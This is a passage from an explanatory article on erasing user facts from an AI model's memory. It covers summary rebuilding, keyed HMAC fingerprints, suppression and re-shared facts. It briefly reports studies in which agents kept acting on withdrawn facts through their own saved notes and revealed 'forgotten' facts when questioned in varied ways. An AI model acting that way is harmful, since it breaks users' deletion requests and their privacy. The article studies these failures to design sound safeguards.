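| 10% of messages deleted | 2.0% | 26.6% |
| The same, after rebuilding | 27.3% | 31.9% |

Rebuilding restored the scores in both setups. After the 1% deletion, the model had to summarize 169 of the 272 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With the smaller groups, it had to rewrite only 57 short passages.

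Working on four messages at a time also gave better answers when nothing had been deleted, perhaps because the model left out less detail. But the model also copied more secrets word for word, 68 of the 71 compared with 60. Small groups therefore make complete removal less work, but they leave more secrets behind when only the original message is deleted.

This approach seems harder to apply to ChatGPT's memory summary, which has to combine information from many conversations, such as a plan in March and a change of mind in September. If the summary drew on 1,000 messages, deleting any one of them would mean withdrawing the summary and rewriting it. The software could limit the work by keeping small notes on each chat and building the summary from those. After a deletion, it would have to replace only a few notes before rewriting the summary.

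The measured losses also exclude an assistant's replies, because the test conversations were between two people and the software treated every message as a source. In ChatGPT, the replies would count as derived texts under LinEra's rule, and the tainted ones would become unreadable too.

### Keeping the fact from being saved again

Even with careful deletion, a background process might read Dana's March chat just before she deletes it and save a note a minute later. An agent can also preserve a fact in its own records. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a filter kept withdrawn facts out of an agent's searches and stopped every unsafe action in the first test. But when the agent had already acted on such a fact and saved a note of its decision, the filter didn't exclude the note because it wasn't marked as withdrawn. In 19 of the 22 runs where the note stayed in memory as current,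 the agent took another unsafe action.

The simplest safeguard is a list of things the assistant must not save, but an entry such as "Don't save that the user lives in Paris" is another copy of the fact. Showing the list to the model also puts the fact back into the context.

Saleh and colleagues avoided this with a keyed fingerprint, a short code that the software calculates from the fact and a secret key:

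fingerprint = HMAC(secret key, "home city: Paris")

HMAC is a standard function that always gives the same code, or fingerprint, for the same text and key. Nobody can turn the fingerprint back into the text. Before saving a new memory, the software calculates the memory's fingerprint and rejects the memory if the fingerprint matches one from an earlier deletion. Each fingerprint takes only 32 bytes.

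The key is important because many facts are easy to guess. If the code were made without a key, anyone who obtained it could try the names of a few thousand cities until one matched. Someone with both the code and the key can still do this, so the company can still check guesses about the deleted fact.

The filter stopped every attempt to save a deleted secret in exactly the same form. But it didn't remove the summary that already contained the secret, so the model still revealed it in about two thirds of new sessions. The filter also lets through any change in wording, because the new text has a different fingerprint. For example, "Home city: paris" and "lives near the Louvre" don't match the fingerprint of "Home city: Paris". In 20 tests with slightly different text, the filter let the text through every time. The researchers wanted this result because the new text was harmless, but a reworded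 secret would also get through.

A filter could catch more versions by comparing embeddings. But as *Forget the Lineage* notes, software can recover much of a text from its embedding, so the filter would again store something close to the fact. The filter could instead block a whole subject, such as the user's home city, without recording which city she deleted. This would reveal less, but it would stop the assistant from learning where she lives now.

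Checking where a new memory came from works regardless of how the memory is worded, and LinEra should do this automatically. If the background process tries to save its note about Dana's job search and lists the March chat as a source, the software can't calculate a key for the note. This depends on the process reporting its sources correctly.

### What suppression can still do

Suppression takes much less work than any of this, and the user can reverse it, but it can look more effective than it is. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, telling an agent to forget a fact reduced leaks from 86% to 38% in one set of tasks and from 100% to 72% in another. Those figures came from one ordinary request per case. When the researchers asked six different questions, the agent revealed the fact in every case they tried. Asking only "What were you told to forget?" revealed it in 87–100% of cases.

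A filter that keeps the text out of the context works better than an instruction, and it could be enough for Dana. It also works as the first step of a deletion, keeping the copies out of use while the software removes them. But the filter has to cover every copy, and a summary that rewords the fact will get past it, just as the agent's notes did.

### When the user shares the fact again

Dana may start looking for a job again in January and want ChatGPT's help. A permanent block on the subject would then be a nuisance, and she might not remember why it was there.

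*LEDGER* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, offers a better rule. A fact the system recorded before the deletion request must never come back, even in answer to a question about the past. The rule doesn't cover what the user says afterwards. If Dana writes in January, "I'm looking for a new job again", the assistant can save that as a new fact, but her search from March stays deleted.

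*LEDGER* treats an ordinary update differently from a deletion. When a user moves from Seattle to Denver, Seattle is no longer her current city, but the system may still need it if she asks where she used to live. If she deletes Seattle, the assistant shouldn't be able to answer that question.

The software has to date each fact by when the user shared it, not by when the assistant saved it. Otherwise, a fact from the March chat would look new if the assistant summarized that chat in October. The message "Forget that I was looking for a job" also shouldn't count as sharing the fact again, even though it mentions the job search.

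Some cases will remain unclear, such as when Dana uploads an old cover letter in November to reuse its layout. The file is new to the account but contains old information. The assistant could use the letter in that chat and save nothing about a job search unless she asks it to. If she does ask, the software should also delete any fingerprint that would block the new memory.
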